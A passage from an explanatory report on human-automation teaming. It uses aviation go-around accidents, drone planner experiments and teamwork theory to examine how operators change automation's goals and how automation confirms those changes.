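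The French investigators then put crews through go-arounds in Boeing 777 and Airbus A330 simulators, with both pilots wearing eye-trackers. *Pilot Flying and Pilot Monitoring's Aircraft State Awareness During Go-Around Execution*, based on these sessions, covers 12 crews who faced an unexpected go-around. The BEA found that the crews had difficulty reading and understanding the mode display, and that the monitoring pilot had a higher workload than the pilot flying and an uneven visual scan.

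The finding about workload matters because airlines rely on the monitoring pilot to catch what the other pilot misses. At Dubai and near Houston, the monitoring pilot was dealing with air traffic control at the critical moment. A sample of twelve crews is too small to establish how common the problem is, but it suggests that these two pilots were not just unlucky or lazy. A go-around gives the monitoring pilot several tasks at once, and checking the mode is easy to postpone.

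*Limitations on the use of eye-tracking data to understand operator awareness* notes that people can look at an indication without becoming aware of it, and can be aware of something they have not looked at directly. It therefore recommends combining eye movements with other evidence, such as what operators report and how they move the controls. This is a reason to trust the 747-400 experiment more than a study that only recorded where pilots looked.

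### Finding an ambiguous display before an accident

Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann developed a formal method that lets designers find places where a display cannot give users the information they need, before a crew is confused. The analyst models the machine as a list of its states and the events that move it from one to another, then builds a second, usually simpler model of what the user believes about the machine. The analyst runs both models on the same events and searches for states in which the display is identical but the machine will behave differently.

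The go-around switch at Dubai makes a good example. Boeing gave the Air Accident Investigation Sector the logic of the 777's autothrottle. In a landing flown by hand, the aircraft counts as on the ground if its radio altimeter reads less than 2 feet and either of two other conditions holds: a main landing gear senses weight, or three seconds have passed. The switch works again once the aircraft is back above 2 feet. In simplified form, this gives a machine with four states:

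| State of the machine | Mode display | Effect of pressing the go-around switch |
|---|---|---|
| Approach (above 25 feet) | SPEED | Changes to go-around |
| Flare (below 25 feet, still in the air) | IDLE | Changes to go-around |
| Touched down | IDLE | None |
| Go-around | THR (thrust) | Go-around already under way |

Three other events change the state. Descending through 25 feet takes the machine from approach to flare, touching the runway takes it from flare to touched down, and lifting off again takes it back to flare.

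Now suppose the pilot's model has only three states, one for each word on the display, and a single rule that pressing the switch always produces thrust. The two models run as follows:

1. At 25 feet, the machine enters flare and the pilot believes the autothrottle is at idle. Both are right about what the switch will do.
2. The wheels touch. The machine moves to touched down, but the display still reads IDLE, so the pilot's belief does not change.
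3. The pilot presses the switch. The machine stays in touched down, while the pilot now believes that thrust is increasing.
4. The aircraft lifts off on its remaining speed. The machine returns to flare, where another press would work, but the pilot sees no reason to press again.

If the pilot had pressed the switch one step earlier, the machine would have gone to go-around and the belief would have been correct. Let *d(s)* be what the display shows in state *s*, and let *f(s, a)* be the state that follows when the user takes action *a*. The display is ambiguous if two states *s* and *t* look the same, *d(s) = d(t)*, but the same action *a* leads to different displays, *d(f(s, a)) ≠ d(f(t, a))*. Here, the flare and touched-down states both show IDLE, but pressing the switch changes the display to THR only in the flare state.

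The example also shows the difference between a design problem and an attention problem. The design problem is that, before the commander pressed the switch, the mode display could not have warned him that pressing it would fail. The attention problem arose afterwards, when the display still read IDLE instead of the THR he expected, and a glance would have revealed the mismatch.

An analyst can remove the ambiguity by changing the display, the machine or the pilot's action. The display could mark the moment when the switch stops working. Making the switch work after touchdown would also solve the problem, but the FAA states in its guidance that an automatic go-around at that point "is not required or appropriate". The investigators preferred that the pilot push the thrust levers forward by hand and then press the switch as the aircraft gains height. Pushing the levers produces thrust in both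 the flare and touched-down states, so the pilot does not need to know which one the machine is in.

The method depends on what the analyst assumes about the user. A pilot who felt the wheels touch could have told the two states apart without the mode display. The crew at Dubai had such clues, including a change in the cockpit noise and two brief movements of the speedbrake lever, but missed them. An analysis that counted these clues as part of the display would have found no ambiguity. Real systems also have many more than four states. The 777's mode display has five autothrottle modes, nine roll modes and ten pitch modes, or up to 450 combinations, without counting whether the wheels are on the ground.

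The method can only test whether a display contains enough information for a user who reads it. The Atlas Air display changed to "GA" when the goal changed, so it would have passed for that event.

### Would a more prominent display help?

After such accidents, people often propose making the mode more conspicuous, with a brighter sign or an audible alert. The Dubai accident did involve a missing alert. US regulations require a caution when an autothrottle disengages, but none when its go-around function becomes unavailable. The 777 alerts its crew if they try to take off in the wrong configuration or land without the gear down, but not if they attempt a go-around with the engines at idle. The Air Accident Investigation Sector pointed out that the aircraft's systems had enough data to detect this, because the flaps and gear were retracting while the airspeed fell. It recommended that Boeing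 add an alert for a go-around with too little thrust.

Boeing objected that alerts during a landing distract the crew and can cause errors, and the investigators agreed in principle. For the same reason, one of the 777's windshear warning systems switches off below 50 feet and the other below 10. If a sign appeared on every landing to show that the go-around switch was disabled, it would also be irrelevant nearly every time, and crews would probably learn to ignore it. An alert that sounded only when a pilot pressed the disabled switch would largely avoid this problem, because nobody presses it during a normal landing.

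Timing is a harder problem. The Dubai crew had about eight seconds between the first press and the last point at which thrust would have saved them. The autothrottle can take around five seconds to move the levers from idle to go-around thrust, and the engines take longer to respond. An alert that sounded only after a check for sufficient thrust could use up much of the available time. One triggered by the failed press could sound at once, but the pilots would still have to hear it, understand it and push the levers. The aircraft did warn of its sinking and low airspeed, which were effects of the mismatch and not its cause, but only as the commander was already pushing the levers forward.

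People under pressure may not take in even a well-timed alert. The Air Accident Investigation Sector attributed the commander's "tunnel vision" to attentional tunnelling, in which someone concentrates on one source of information, one explanation or one task for too long. An automated voice called "long landing" twice as he began the go-around, when he had most to do. Pilots are more likely to notice a louder or brighter signal, but the Atlas Air crew missed "GA" even though it was displayed in two places at once.

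Displaying a mode more prominently also does not help pilots who read it without understanding its consequences, as happened in the 747-400 experiment. "IDLE" normally appears during a landing. To recognise it as a danger, the commander would have had to connect it with the switch he had just pressed. A message that thrust was not increasing would have spared him that step, although he could still have overlooked it, like any other message.

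Some remedies need no new display. If the procedure had required the pilots to say aloud that thrust was increasing, the absence of that call would have revealed that they had not checked it. This is more likely to work if the monitoring pilot has time for it. According to SKYbrary, controllers at Dubai had no guidance on avoiding unnecessary radio calls during a go-around. The tower's new instructions reached the co-pilot just after the commander called for the landing gear to be raised, at about the last moment when more thrust could have saved the aircraft.

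## How can an operator tell automation that priorities have changed?

The captain at Nagoya read the mode display correctly, but he and the co-pilot apparently did not know how to switch from go-around mode back to a landing. Noticing a mismatch helps only if the operator can give the automation a new goal in time. How long that takes depends partly on how much detail the operator has to specify. Endsley's 2015 report for the U.S. Air Force calls this "control granularity" and lists four levels (manual, programmable, playbook and goal-based control), but gives no times for them.

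### Four levels of command

Suppose a drone is surveying a flooded valley when its operator learns that someone is injured at a known spot. Reaching that person quickly now matters more than finishing the survey.

Under manual control, the operator steers the drone there. There is no stored goal to change, so the drone responds as soon as the operator's control signal arrives. For remotely operated vehicles, the U.S. Air Force report mentions delays of two seconds or more, which can make direct control much worse. The operator also has to keep steering, which leaves little attention for anything else.

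With programmable control, the operator enters each task and its settings. To divert the drone, the operator must delete the remaining survey waypoints, enter a new route, height and speed, and specify what the drone should do when it arrives. Changing one number may take a few seconds, but entering a whole route could take minutes. The operator can also forget an entry, as the Bristol crew did with the altitude for their go-around.

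With playbook control, the operator chooses from prepared sequences, or plays. The drone's operator might select "go to casualty" and mark a point on the map, which should take seconds. An airliner's go-around switch works like a play, because one press gives the autopilot and autothrottle a new goal. A play is this fast only if someone has prepared a suitable one and the system will accept it at that moment. The 777 at Dubai did not accept the go-around command when the crew pressed the switch.

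At the goal-based level, the operator specifies only that the drone should reach the casualty as soon as possible, and a planning program works out how. Stating the goal can be quick, but the program needs time to plan, and the operator may want to check the result. Clare, Cummings and colleagues (2012), in *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm*, cite an experiment on planning drone missions in which each search by the algorithm took 20 to 30 seconds and the whole process took up to 15 minutes. The participants were planning before a mission, when delays do less harm.

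According to Endsley's report, workload should fall as commands become less detailed, but people who queue up many tasks in advance lose situation awareness. Goal-based control could therefore make it easier for the operator to give the automation a new goal but harder to notice that it needs one.

### Delegating with a playbook

An operator may want to use several of these levels in the same mission. *Designing for Flexible Interaction Between Humans and Automation* (Miller and Parasuraman, 2007) proposed an interface for this, modelled on how people delegate to each other. A supervisor can give an experienced subordinate a whole job in a few words or spell out the parts that matter. The subordinate can fill in the rest because both know what the job normally involves. The interface provides this shared knowledge through a task model, which breaks each mission into tasks and each task into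 smaller ones. The operator can give instructions at any level of this breakdown.

Miller, in *Delegation Architectures* (2005), describes how an operator used a prototype to plan a mission for uncrewed combat aircraft:

1. The operator selects a type of mission, such as "airfield denial".
2. The task model already includes the usual phases of flying in, attacking and leaving. The operator supplies a target, a home base, a staging point and a rendezvous point.
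3. The operator can add detail, such as whether the aircraft fly in formation, or leave these choices open.
4. A planning program completes the plan, or reports that it cannot, for instance because the target is too far away for the fuel on board.

An operator could produce a workable plan for several aircraft with as few as five selections, presumably the mission type and the four points.

Miller distinguishes five kinds of instruction that an operator can combine: a goal to reach, a plan to follow, things to avoid, things to include, and a policy for how valuable different outcomes are. Combining them is useful when priorities change because often only part of the operator's goal is different. If a valley becomes dangerous halfway through a mission, the operator could forbid flying through it and leave the rest of the plan to the automation. The prototype handled only plans and things to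 include, although Miller thought the same design could support goals and prohibitions.

The prototype was also for planning before take-off. Changing the plan in flight is harder because a play may assume a situation that no longer exists. In Miller's example, an operator orders an airfield denial mission from a drone that is already circling. The standard play begins with a take-off, so the system has to recognise that this step is unnecessary.

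Miller and Parasuraman concluded that delegation could improve performance while keeping workload manageable, and they illustrated the idea with a prototype and a usage scenario. Two years earlier, Miller had acknowledged that his team had not yet tested its prototypes rigorously with human operators. *A flexible delegation-type interface enhances system performance in human supervision* (Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues, 2005) provides some experimental support. It reports three experiments based on a game of capture the flag, in which participants supervised up to eight simulated robots by choosing plays, setting waypoints by hand, or both. The researchers found that the flexible interface improved performance. Clare and colleagues accept that playbooks have worked in experiments, but suspect that a fixed set of plays is too limiting for missions with unexpected events.

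### How a planner weighs competing goals

A policy is the most abstract of Miller's five kinds of instruction. In one of his systems, military commanders set the value of different requests for network capacity. A request for weather information might have an importance of 0.2, but 0.8 if it came from a reconnaissance task and concerned a particular satellite and division. The system applied the most specific rule that matched. Commanders wrote these rules in advance, so when circumstances changed, a different rule would sometimes apply without a new command.

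Many automated planners also represent priorities as numbers. They score each possible plan with a formula called an objective function, and choose the plan with the highest score. A common form is a weighted sum:

*U(x) = Σ wᵢ fᵢ(x)*

Here *x* is a plan, each *fᵢ(x)* measures how well the plan does on one outcome, and the weight *wᵢ* sets how much that outcome counts. In the flooded valley, the two outcomes are the area covered and the speed of reaching the casualty, each scored from 0 to 1. Plan A continues the survey and passes the casualty late. Plan B goes to the casualty early and covers less ground.

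| Plan | Area covered | Speed to casualty | Score with weights 0.8 (area) and 0.2 (speed) | Score with weights 0.2 (area) and 0.8 (speed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.76 | 0.34 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.80 |

After the news of the casualty, the second pair of weights describes what the operator wants instead of the first, so the better plan changes from A to B. If nobody changes the planner's weights, it keeps choosing A, which is still the correct result for the old priorities.

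Let *U′* be the score under the new weights, *x₀* the plan that was best under the old weights and *x₁* the plan that is best under the new ones. The loss from keeping the old plan is

*L = U′(x₁) − U′(x₀)*

In this example, *L* = 0.80 − 0.34 = 0.46. The loss is never negative, and it is zero if the old plan is still best. A small change in priorities may therefore need no change of plan. If the weights add up to 1, plan A remains better until the weight on speed reaches about 0.42. Plan B then becomes better, even though the operator still cares more about area than speed.

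### When it is too late to change

Changing plans usually carries a penalty, since the drone may have to fly back over ground it has already covered, or the operator may have to stop doing something else. If this penalty is *c*, changing is worthwhile when *L* is greater than *c*. If *c* is 0.10, moving from plan A to plan B at the start of the mission would still gain 0.36.

The gain shrinks as the mission goes on. As a simple model, suppose a plan's value builds up evenly over time, and let *t* be the fraction of the mission that has passed. A change at that point gains

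*L(1 − t) − c*

This is positive only while *t* is less than 1 − *c*/*L*, which here is about 0.78. In a 20-minute mission, changing would stop being worthwhile after just over 15 and a half minutes. If the drone were flying away from the casualty, the switching cost *c* would also rise. If it rose steadily from 0.10 to 0.30 over the mission, the cut-off would come just before 11 minutes.

In the same model, a slightly worse plan can be the better choice if the operator can order it faster. Suppose a prepared play scores 0.76 under the new weights, a little below plan B, but takes 20 seconds to select, while plan B takes three minutes to program. Ignoring the switching cost, the play gains about 0.41 over keeping plan A, and plan B gains about 0.39.

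Real missions rarely lose value this evenly. At Dubai, thrust could have saved the aircraft only if applied within about the first eight seconds. With a deadline like this, a command method that is a few seconds slower on average can be useless.

### An experiment with adjustable priorities

Clare and colleagues tested whether operators benefit from being able to change a planner's objective function during a mission. Thirty people, mostly students and only one with military experience, each supervised four simulated vehicles: two unarmed drones, a boat and an armed drone. The vehicles searched for hidden targets, tracked them and destroyed hostile ones. The planner proposed schedules, which the operator could accept, reject or modify. Only the operator could identify targets and approve weapon launches.

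Each participant used one of three versions of the planner. The first had a fixed objective function. The others let the operator choose among five priorities: covering area, carrying out search tasks the operator had created, tracking targets, destroying hostile targets and saving fuel. The single-choice version let operators select only one priority at a time, while the multiple-choice version let them select any combination.

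A selected priority had a weight of 1.0 and an unselected one 0.05, except that destroying hostile targets had a weight of zero unless the operator selected it, so that the planner would not schedule attacks without permission. The researchers did not let people enter their own numbers because people who start from an existing number tend to adjust it too little. This made the controls simple but coarse. For example, selecting all five priorities made them equally important.

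Everyone completed two 20-minute missions. In one, the instructions stayed the same. In the other, new instructions arrived every five minutes:

- At the start, operators had to cover as much area as possible and not destroy any hostile targets.
- After 5 minutes, they had to search two particular areas, then track known targets, and still not destroy any.
- After 10 minutes, they had to track all targets closely, then save fuel, then destroy hostile targets.
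- After 15 minutes, destroying all hostile targets became a high priority.

The three versions did not differ significantly on any measure of overall mission performance: area searched, targets found and tracked, or hostile targets destroyed. But the single-choice group found more targets than the other two groups in the first five minutes of the changing mission, when finding targets was the main task. A control that forces the operator to pick one priority probably works best when the mission has only one priority.

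The same group also made the most serious errors. Three of its members destroyed a hostile target in the first ten minutes of the changing mission, when their instructions forbade it, and nobody in the other groups did. The planner scheduled attacks only if the operator had selected that priority, and the operator then had to approve the launch. These three must have done both, so the planner was following their settings when they broke their instructions. Clare and colleagues thought the single-choice version made mistakes more likely because it required so much adjustment, but they could not rule out inexperience or poor training. Three people are also too few to establish how large this risk is.

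The multiple-choice group rated their own performance and confidence highest. They reclassified unknown targets more accurately than the fixed group when new intelligence arrived, which the researchers used as one measure of situation awareness. They also answered questions about the mission more accurately than the single-choice group, but their lead over the fixed group on these questions was not quite statistically significant.

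Adjustable priorities may still improve overall performance, even though the experiment found no difference. With ten people in each group, it could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The fixed group could also influence the planner by creating search tasks and by giving targets a high, medium or low priority. It is unclear how much the adjustable weights themselves improved awareness, since changing them also makes operators think about their goals.

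Performance is difficult to measure when operators have their own priorities. Clare and colleagues cite an earlier planning experiment by Forest and colleagues, in which six participants could change the weights on factors such as risk, distance and mission time. The best plans came from an interface without adjustable weights when plans were judged only by target value and mission time, but the participants said afterwards that they had also considered risk and other factors. Similarly, plan B looks like a mistake if an evaluator scores it with the weights from before the casualty. Experimenters need to establish what the operator was trying to achieve before they can tell whether changing the weights helped.

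### Changing limits instead of goals

A more recent design gives operators more control over the automation's limits than over its goals. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2025) describes STARS, a three-year US Air Force Research Laboratory project on satellites that inspect or dock with other spacecraft. A neural network, trained by trial and error in simulation, proposes each movement. A separate safety filter checks each command and alters any that would break limits on things such as distance from other spacecraft, battery charge and fuel use.

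The operator supervises this system through a "directability dashboard", where they can rank the limits by dragging tiles up or down, change their values, and switch them on or off. To change the goal, the operator picks another pretrained network, such as one that saves fuel or one that acts more aggressively. The interface can also show several courses of action with their predicted paths, and the operator can substitute a manual plan. If the system performs unacceptably, the operator can override it with scripted commands.

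The team had hoped to let operators change the weights on mission goals in real time, as in the drone experiment. Researchers in the programme trained networks to work with a range of weights, and these networks used significantly less fuel than ordinary ones while still inspecting well. However, the team judged the method too immature to include in the interface.

This restricts what an operator can do when priorities change. If an inspection suddenly becomes urgent, raising the fuel limit permits faster manoeuvres, but a network trained to save fuel will probably go on saving it. The operator needs a network that someone trained for speed before the mission. Clare's participants could change the planner's objective with a few clicks, but their interface had no comparable set of safety limits to adjust. No evidence yet shows which arrangement works better for operators, because the STARS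 screens are mock-ups and the team left user studies to future work.

Limits can still express some wishes that weights cannot. Suppose the flood drone has a third option, plan C, which scores 0.6 on area and 0.5 on speed. An operator who wants at least 0.5 on both can set that as the limit for each, and the planner will select plan C because no other plan meets both limits. No pair of weights would make plan C the planner's first choice, because plan A scores higher whenever the weight on speed is below 0.5, and plan B scores higher whenever that weight is above about 0.33.

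### Concerns the planner does not represent

An operator cannot use weights to express a concern that is missing from the planner's formula. Suppose two routes cover the same area and reach the casualty at the same time, but one passes close to a rescue helicopter. If the formula doesn't include distance from helicopters, both routes get the same score whatever weights the operator gives to area and speed, so changing those weights cannot make the planner rank the safer route higher.

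Clare and colleagues describe this as a general weakness of such planners, which account only for the measurable quantities their designers chose. Their experiment largely avoided the problem because they chose the five priorities to match their performance measures closely and told participants how they would be judged. Even so, one person in the multiple-choice group wrote, "I felt like I had to trick it into doing things."

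Adding more terms to the formula helps only with concerns that designers can foresee, and each term gives the operator another setting to understand. Clare and colleagues also cite the developers of a scheduler for Air Force satellites, who argued that a formula written in advance would struggle to capture everything a person considers. The scheduler's users sometimes chose a plan that broke its constraints and then corrected it by hand.

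A direct command can avoid the problem because the automation does not need to represent the reason for the command. The autopilot at Newcastle had no information about birds on the runway, but pressing the go-around switch would still have made it climb. The operator of the flood drone could bar it from an area around the helicopter or send it along a different route. This is a strong argument for keeping plays, prohibitions and manual control available even when a planner accepts goals and weights.

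### The added workload

Any way of changing the automation's goal gives the operator another task, often at the busiest moment. Miller compares this to working with a poorly trained subordinate, where delegating can cause more work than it saves.

Clare and colleagues found no such penalty. The three groups did not differ in how much of the mission they were busy, how busy they felt or how long they used the planning screen. During the mission with changing instructions, both groups with adjustable priorities answered an early question faster than the fixed group, and the multiple-choice group also answered a later one faster. The researchers took this as a sign of spare mental capacity. They also cited an earlier study of a resource allocation tool, in which people who could rank the criteria for an automated search needed far fewer steps than people who worked more manually, and performed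 about as well.

The design of the controls affected how often operators changed the objective function. Over a 20-minute mission, the single-choice group changed it an average of 28.3 times, about once every 42 seconds. The multiple-choice group changed it an average of 12.4 times, about once every 97 seconds. When an operator has several priorities at once, a control that accepts only one makes them switch back and forth to get an acceptable plan.

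These results may not apply to overloaded operators, because the researchers concluded that their participants were nowhere near the limit of what they could handle. A crew starting a go-around also has much less time. The nine seconds of conflict at Paris would have been too short to compare plans or consider weights. A single familiar control suits such urgent decisions better than adjustable priorities, which work for decisions that can wait a minute or so.

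Plays make commands easier to give, but they can make the system harder to learn and monitor. Endsley's report advises designers to avoid adding modes because each one makes the automation harder to understand. A large playbook, or a long list of pretrained networks, could create the same problem if the operator has to remember differences in how the entries behave. The operator also needs confirmation that the automation has received the new goal, as the Dubai accident showed.

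## What must operator and automation share to change goals together?

Pressing a go-around switch can give an autopilot a new goal, and a mode display can confirm the change. When two people change plans together, each usually also knows that the other has heard and can count on the other to speak up if the new plan fails. Around 1990, a group of artificial intelligence researchers tried to define what such partners share. Cohen and Levesque (1991), in *Teamwork*, argued that acting as a team takes extra effort but lets members share a task in a way that withstands certain failures and misunderstandings.

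### Two drivers in a convoy

*On Acting Together* (Levesque, Cohen and Nunes, 1990) gives the example of two people driving in convoy. Driver A leads until driver B knows the way home. Suppose each intends to do his part as long as the other does, and both know this. If A realises he doesn't know where B lives, he has no reason to go on leading, and nothing in the arrangement stops him from speeding away without telling B.

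The convoy can also break up when neither driver has changed his mind. If B pulls over with car trouble, A may drive on, thinking B now knows the way. B may even avoid pulling over because he expects A to think this. A pilot can have the same difficulty with an autopilot, since an unexpected pitch-up might mean that the autopilot has changed its goal or that it is correcting for a gust.

To hold the convoy together, Levesque and colleagues define a joint persistent goal. Let *x* and *y* be the two members, *p* the outcome they want, and *q* their reason for wanting it. *MB* stands for mutual belief: both believe something, both believe that both believe it, and so on. The symbol ◇*p* means that *p* will be true at some point, and □¬*p* means that it never will be. The members have a joint persistent goal if three conditions hold:

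1. *MB*(¬*p*): they mutually believe that *p* is not yet true.
2. *MB*(*x* wants ◇*p*, and *y* wants ◇*p*): they mutually believe that both want it.
3. They go on mutually believing that each has *p* as a "weak goal" until *MB*(*p*), *MB*(□¬*p*) or *MB*(¬*q*), which means until they mutually believe that *p* is achieved, impossible or irrelevant.

Member *x* has *p* as a weak goal if *x* believes that *p* is not yet true and wants it to be, which is the normal case, or if *x* has privately concluded that *p* is achieved, impossible or irrelevant and is committed to making this mutually believed. The 1990 definition applied this commitment only to achieved and impossible goals. Tambe's 1997 paper *Towards Flexible Teamwork*, which applied the theory to software agents, restated the definition with irrelevant goals included.

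The weak goal solves a logical problem that arises when one member, *x*, learns that *p* is impossible before the other member, *y*, does. A simpler definition would require both to keep pursuing *p* until they mutually believe it is over, but *x* can't pursue something it knows is impossible. With the weak goal, *x* stops pursuing *p* and commits to telling *y*. Meanwhile, *y* can keep working without constantly checking on *x*, because *x* will tell *y* if the work has become pointless.

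### The cancelled landing at Paris

In the Paris incident of 2011, *p* was a landing from that approach and *q* was the crew's wish to land. When the co-pilot called "go-around", the landing had become irrelevant, though it had not been achieved and was still possible because the aircraft could have landed itself. Priority shifts often take this form, which is why the reason *q* matters. Without it, a pilot would, under the theory, stay committed to an unwanted landing for as long as the aircraft could still land.

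The theory requires several beliefs on each side. An autopilot has some data that can stand in for beliefs, but not for all of them:

| Belief | Crew | Autopilot |
|---|---|---|
| The aircraft has not landed yet | Yes | Sensor data serve this purpose |
| Both sides are working towards a landing | Yes, from the mode display | It has a landing mode, but no record of the crew's wishes beyond the settings they chose |
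| The crew no longer wants to land | Yes, once they agree to go around | No, although a go-around command would replace the landing mode |
| The other side knows that the goal has changed | They can check the mode display | It has no record of what the crew knows |
| Both sides are now working towards a climb | Yes, if the display confirms it | It can have a go-around mode, but no separate belief about the crew's goal |

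The autopilot can fly a go-around without most of these beliefs because the switch directly replaces its goal. But it has no record of what the crew knows or wants, so it cannot detect when the crew is mistaken about its mode.

The automation must also alert the crew to changes in what it can do. At Paris, the landing system alerted the crew when its status dropped. At Dubai, the autothrottle's logic had disabled the go-around switch, but no alert told the commander this when the switch was pressed.

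### Why unreliable messages cannot create common knowledge

Levesque and colleagues assumed for simplicity that the members can always reach mutual belief. Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, proved that a closely related state is often out of reach. They write *Eφ* when everyone in a group knows the fact *φ*, *E²φ* when everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. The fact is common knowledge, *Cφ*, when every level holds:

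*Cφ = Eφ ∧ E²φ ∧ E³φ ∧ …*

Their main example is a puzzle about two generals on separate hills. They will win if they attack together, but either will lose if he attacks alone. They can communicate only by messenger, and the enemy may capture him. General A sends a message proposing an attack at dawn, and it arrives. B now knows the plan, but A does not know that B knows, so B sends an acknowledgement. When it arrives, A knows that B knows, but B does not know that the acknowledgement got through. Each delivery adds at most one level of knowledge.

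No number of messages is enough. Suppose *n* is the smallest number of deliveries with which a plan can guarantee a joint attack. At least one is needed, because otherwise B never hears of the attack. The sender of the last message must attack without knowing whether it arrived. Since the plan guarantees that both generals attack or neither does, the other general must also attack whether or not the message arrives. The plan would therefore work with *n* − 1 deliveries, which contradicts the assumption.

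Halpern and Moses proved more generally that if any message can fail to arrive, no fact becomes common knowledge unless it would have done so without messages. Guaranteed delivery does not solve the problem if the timing is uncertain. Suppose that every message arrives either immediately or after a delay of *ε*. The sender must wait *ε* to be sure that the receiver knows, and every further round of "I know that you know" takes another *ε*. Common knowledge needs infinitely many rounds, so the two never reach it. With a shared clock, if a message includes its sending time and is certain to arrive within *ε*, the fact that it was sent becomes common knowledge *ε* after that time.

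Halpern and Moses acknowledge that people and computers reach agreements all the time in practice. They explain that full common knowledge is needed only to guarantee exactly simultaneous action. For actions that may happen slightly apart, a weaker state is enough, in which everyone learns the fact within a short interval. If messages can get lost, a protocol can still make it very likely that both sides act. *Common Knowledge, Regained* (2023) proposes a definition of common knowledge that works in changing situations where the traditional kind does not arise.

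### What acknowledgement and readback add

A cancelled landing is easier than the generals' problem because the pilot can act alone. If the autopilot does not respond to a go-around command, the pilot can disconnect it and climb by hand. The crew therefore needs to know that the automation has the new goal, and one truthful acknowledgement is enough. The autopilot can start climbing without confirmation that the crew has seen the acknowledgement. Before handing control back, it would need confirmation from the pilot, because a handover is safe only if the pilot has understood that it is happening.

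Operators can also use acknowledgements to decide when to resend a goal. Suppose a radio link randomly loses one message in ten in each direction, and a drone operator sends a new goal up to three times, stopping when an acknowledgement arrives. The drone receives the goal in 99.9 percent of cases, compared with 90 percent for a single attempt. The operator receives an acknowledgement in about 99.3 percent. In about 0.6 percent of cases, the drone has changed its goal but the operator cannot tell. Resending cannot eliminate this uncertainty, but it makes it small enough to plan for.

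Repetition takes time, however, and three attempts at two seconds each would use six of the eight seconds available at Dubai. The commands must also be safe to repeat. Repeating "climb to 3,000 feet" is safe because the target altitude stays the same, but repeating "climb another 1,000 feet" could make the aircraft climb 2,000 feet.

In a readback, the receiver acknowledges a message by repeating its content, as pilots do with controllers' instructions. The sender can then catch errors as well as lost messages. *Confirmations and Joint Action* (Cohen and Levesque, 1991) argues that speakers in an experiment on task-oriented dialogue confirmed often because they jointly intended to complete the task, which gave them the goals behind their confirmations.

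A mode display is only a partial readback, because it shows that a mode has changed but the pilot may have to look elsewhere for the target that goes with it. At Stansted, a combined readback such as "go-around, level off at 100 feet" would have made the wrong altitude hard to miss for a crew that listened. A readback also has to be accurate, and the A300's display at Nagoya could confirm a mode change that was only half complete.

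### When telling is worth the cost

Messages take up time and attention, so team members should not pass on everything. Tambe worked on this problem with teams of simulated helicopter pilots for military training exercises. His early agents coordinated by following plans that he and his colleagues had written for particular situations, and they often failed in unexpected ways. In one case, a commander finished fighting and flew home without the rest of the company. In another, the only scout crashed into a hillside and the others waited indefinitely for its report.

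Tambe then built STEAM, a general set of teamwork rules based largely on joint persistent goals. To start a team task, the leader broadcasts a request, the others confirm, and the leader repeats the request if the confirmations do not arrive in time. An agent that finds a reason to end the task tells the others before it stops. In benchmark runs, these rules prevented almost all the earlier failures. Under these rules, the commander's first press of the switch at Dubai was a request that was neither confirmed nor refused, which was a reason to try again.

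STEAM also weighs whether each message is worth sending. Let *τ* be the probability that the others do not already know a fact, *M* the cost of acting at cross purposes if they don't, and *S* the cost of sending the message. If *B* is the benefit of ending the task together, telling them is worth *B − S* and keeping quiet is worth *B − τM* on average. An agent should therefore tell them when

*τM > S*

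In good visibility, STEAM's pilots announce enemy tanks but not their own arrival at a waypoint. The other pilots can probably see both, but missing the tanks would be very harmful, while missing the arrival would matter little.

Tambe extended the rule to cases where the agent is unsure whether an event really affects the task. Let *δ* be the probability that it does, and *N* the cost of a needless interruption. The agent should then speak up when

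*δτM > S + (1 − δ)N*

This inequality helps explain when a 777 should alert its crew to a disabled go-around switch. Suppose *M* = 1,000, *S* = 1, *N* = 5 and *τ* = 0.9, all invented values. If one landing in a thousand leads to a go-around after touchdown, *δ* is 0.001 for an alert at every touchdown. The left side is then 0.9 and the right side about 6, so the alert does more harm than good. Once the pilot presses the switch, *δ* is close to 1. The left side is then about 900 and the right side about 1, so the alert should sound.

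Tambe compared three versions of a four-helicopter team under six conditions, such as poor visibility and a higher penalty for communicating. The "balanced" team used the rule, the "cautious" team always communicated, and the "reckless" team communicated only when a mistake would have serious consequences. The balanced and cautious teams completed the mission in every condition, but the cautious team sent 10 to 20 times as many messages. The reckless team got stuck on the way to the battle position even in normal conditions. In a different mission, escorting transport helicopters, the reckless team succeeded with only one or two messages, but it performed badly when Tambe made the transports arrive late.

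These results support selective communication among software agents, whose designers set the costs at rough values such as low, medium or high. With people, the probability *τ* is harder to estimate. STEAM assumes that teammates in the same place can see the same things. An autothrottle designed on that assumption would treat "IDLE" on the mode display as known to the crew, and would not alert them when they most needed it. Automation that selects what to report to people has to allow for the chance that they have not noticed what is already displayed.

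### Sharing the plan as well as the goal

Team members can agree on a goal and still pursue it in ways that cancel each other out, as the pilot and autopilot did during the go-around at Moscow. STEAM addresses this by having the team agree on each step that involves everyone, as well as on the overall goal.

The message that ends one task can also carry the information needed for the next. When a STEAM helicopter sees a tank on its route, it sends the others a single message to stop following the flight plan and evade, along with the tank's position and direction. In the go-arounds at Bristol and Stansted, the new goal was not linked to its target altitude in this way. A go-around command that also set the new altitude, or prompted for it, would have linked them.

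STEAM can also store which parts of a task are essential, including whether the task needs every member to do their part or only one of them. A go-around needs both thrust and an upward path. The thrust was missing at Dubai, and the upward path was missing at Paris. Software that treated both as essential could report which one was missing. At Paris, though, it would first have needed a signal that a go-around was under way, because the crew had not activated that mode.

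### What each side should know about the other

The U.S. Air Force report gives a broader list of what an operator and automation should know about each other. It has eleven items, arranged by the three levels of situation awareness:

- Perception: the other side's current goals, its assigned tasks and their progress, the status of the automation, and whether the data are valid.
- Comprehension: how the other side's tasks affect one's own tasks, the goals, and the system and its environment, and whether the other side can do what it is supposed to do.
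- Projection: the other side's strategies or plans, and its projected actions.

The operator and the automation should each share these same items with the other. The autopilot should indicate to the crew that it is about to descend, and the crew should indicate to the autopilot that they are about to climb. Endsley wants them to exchange interpretations and predictions as well as data. For this, the automation would need a model of how the operator understands the situation, so that it could estimate what a piece of information means to them.

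This list would have covered the critical fact in each case, which was the autopilot's goal at Paris and the autothrottle's inability to respond at Dubai. But it does not specify when one side should tell the other, or which item comes first. Nobody can review eleven items in the first seconds of a go-around. Tambe's rule could help set the order by putting first the information that the other side probably lacks and whose absence would do the most harm.

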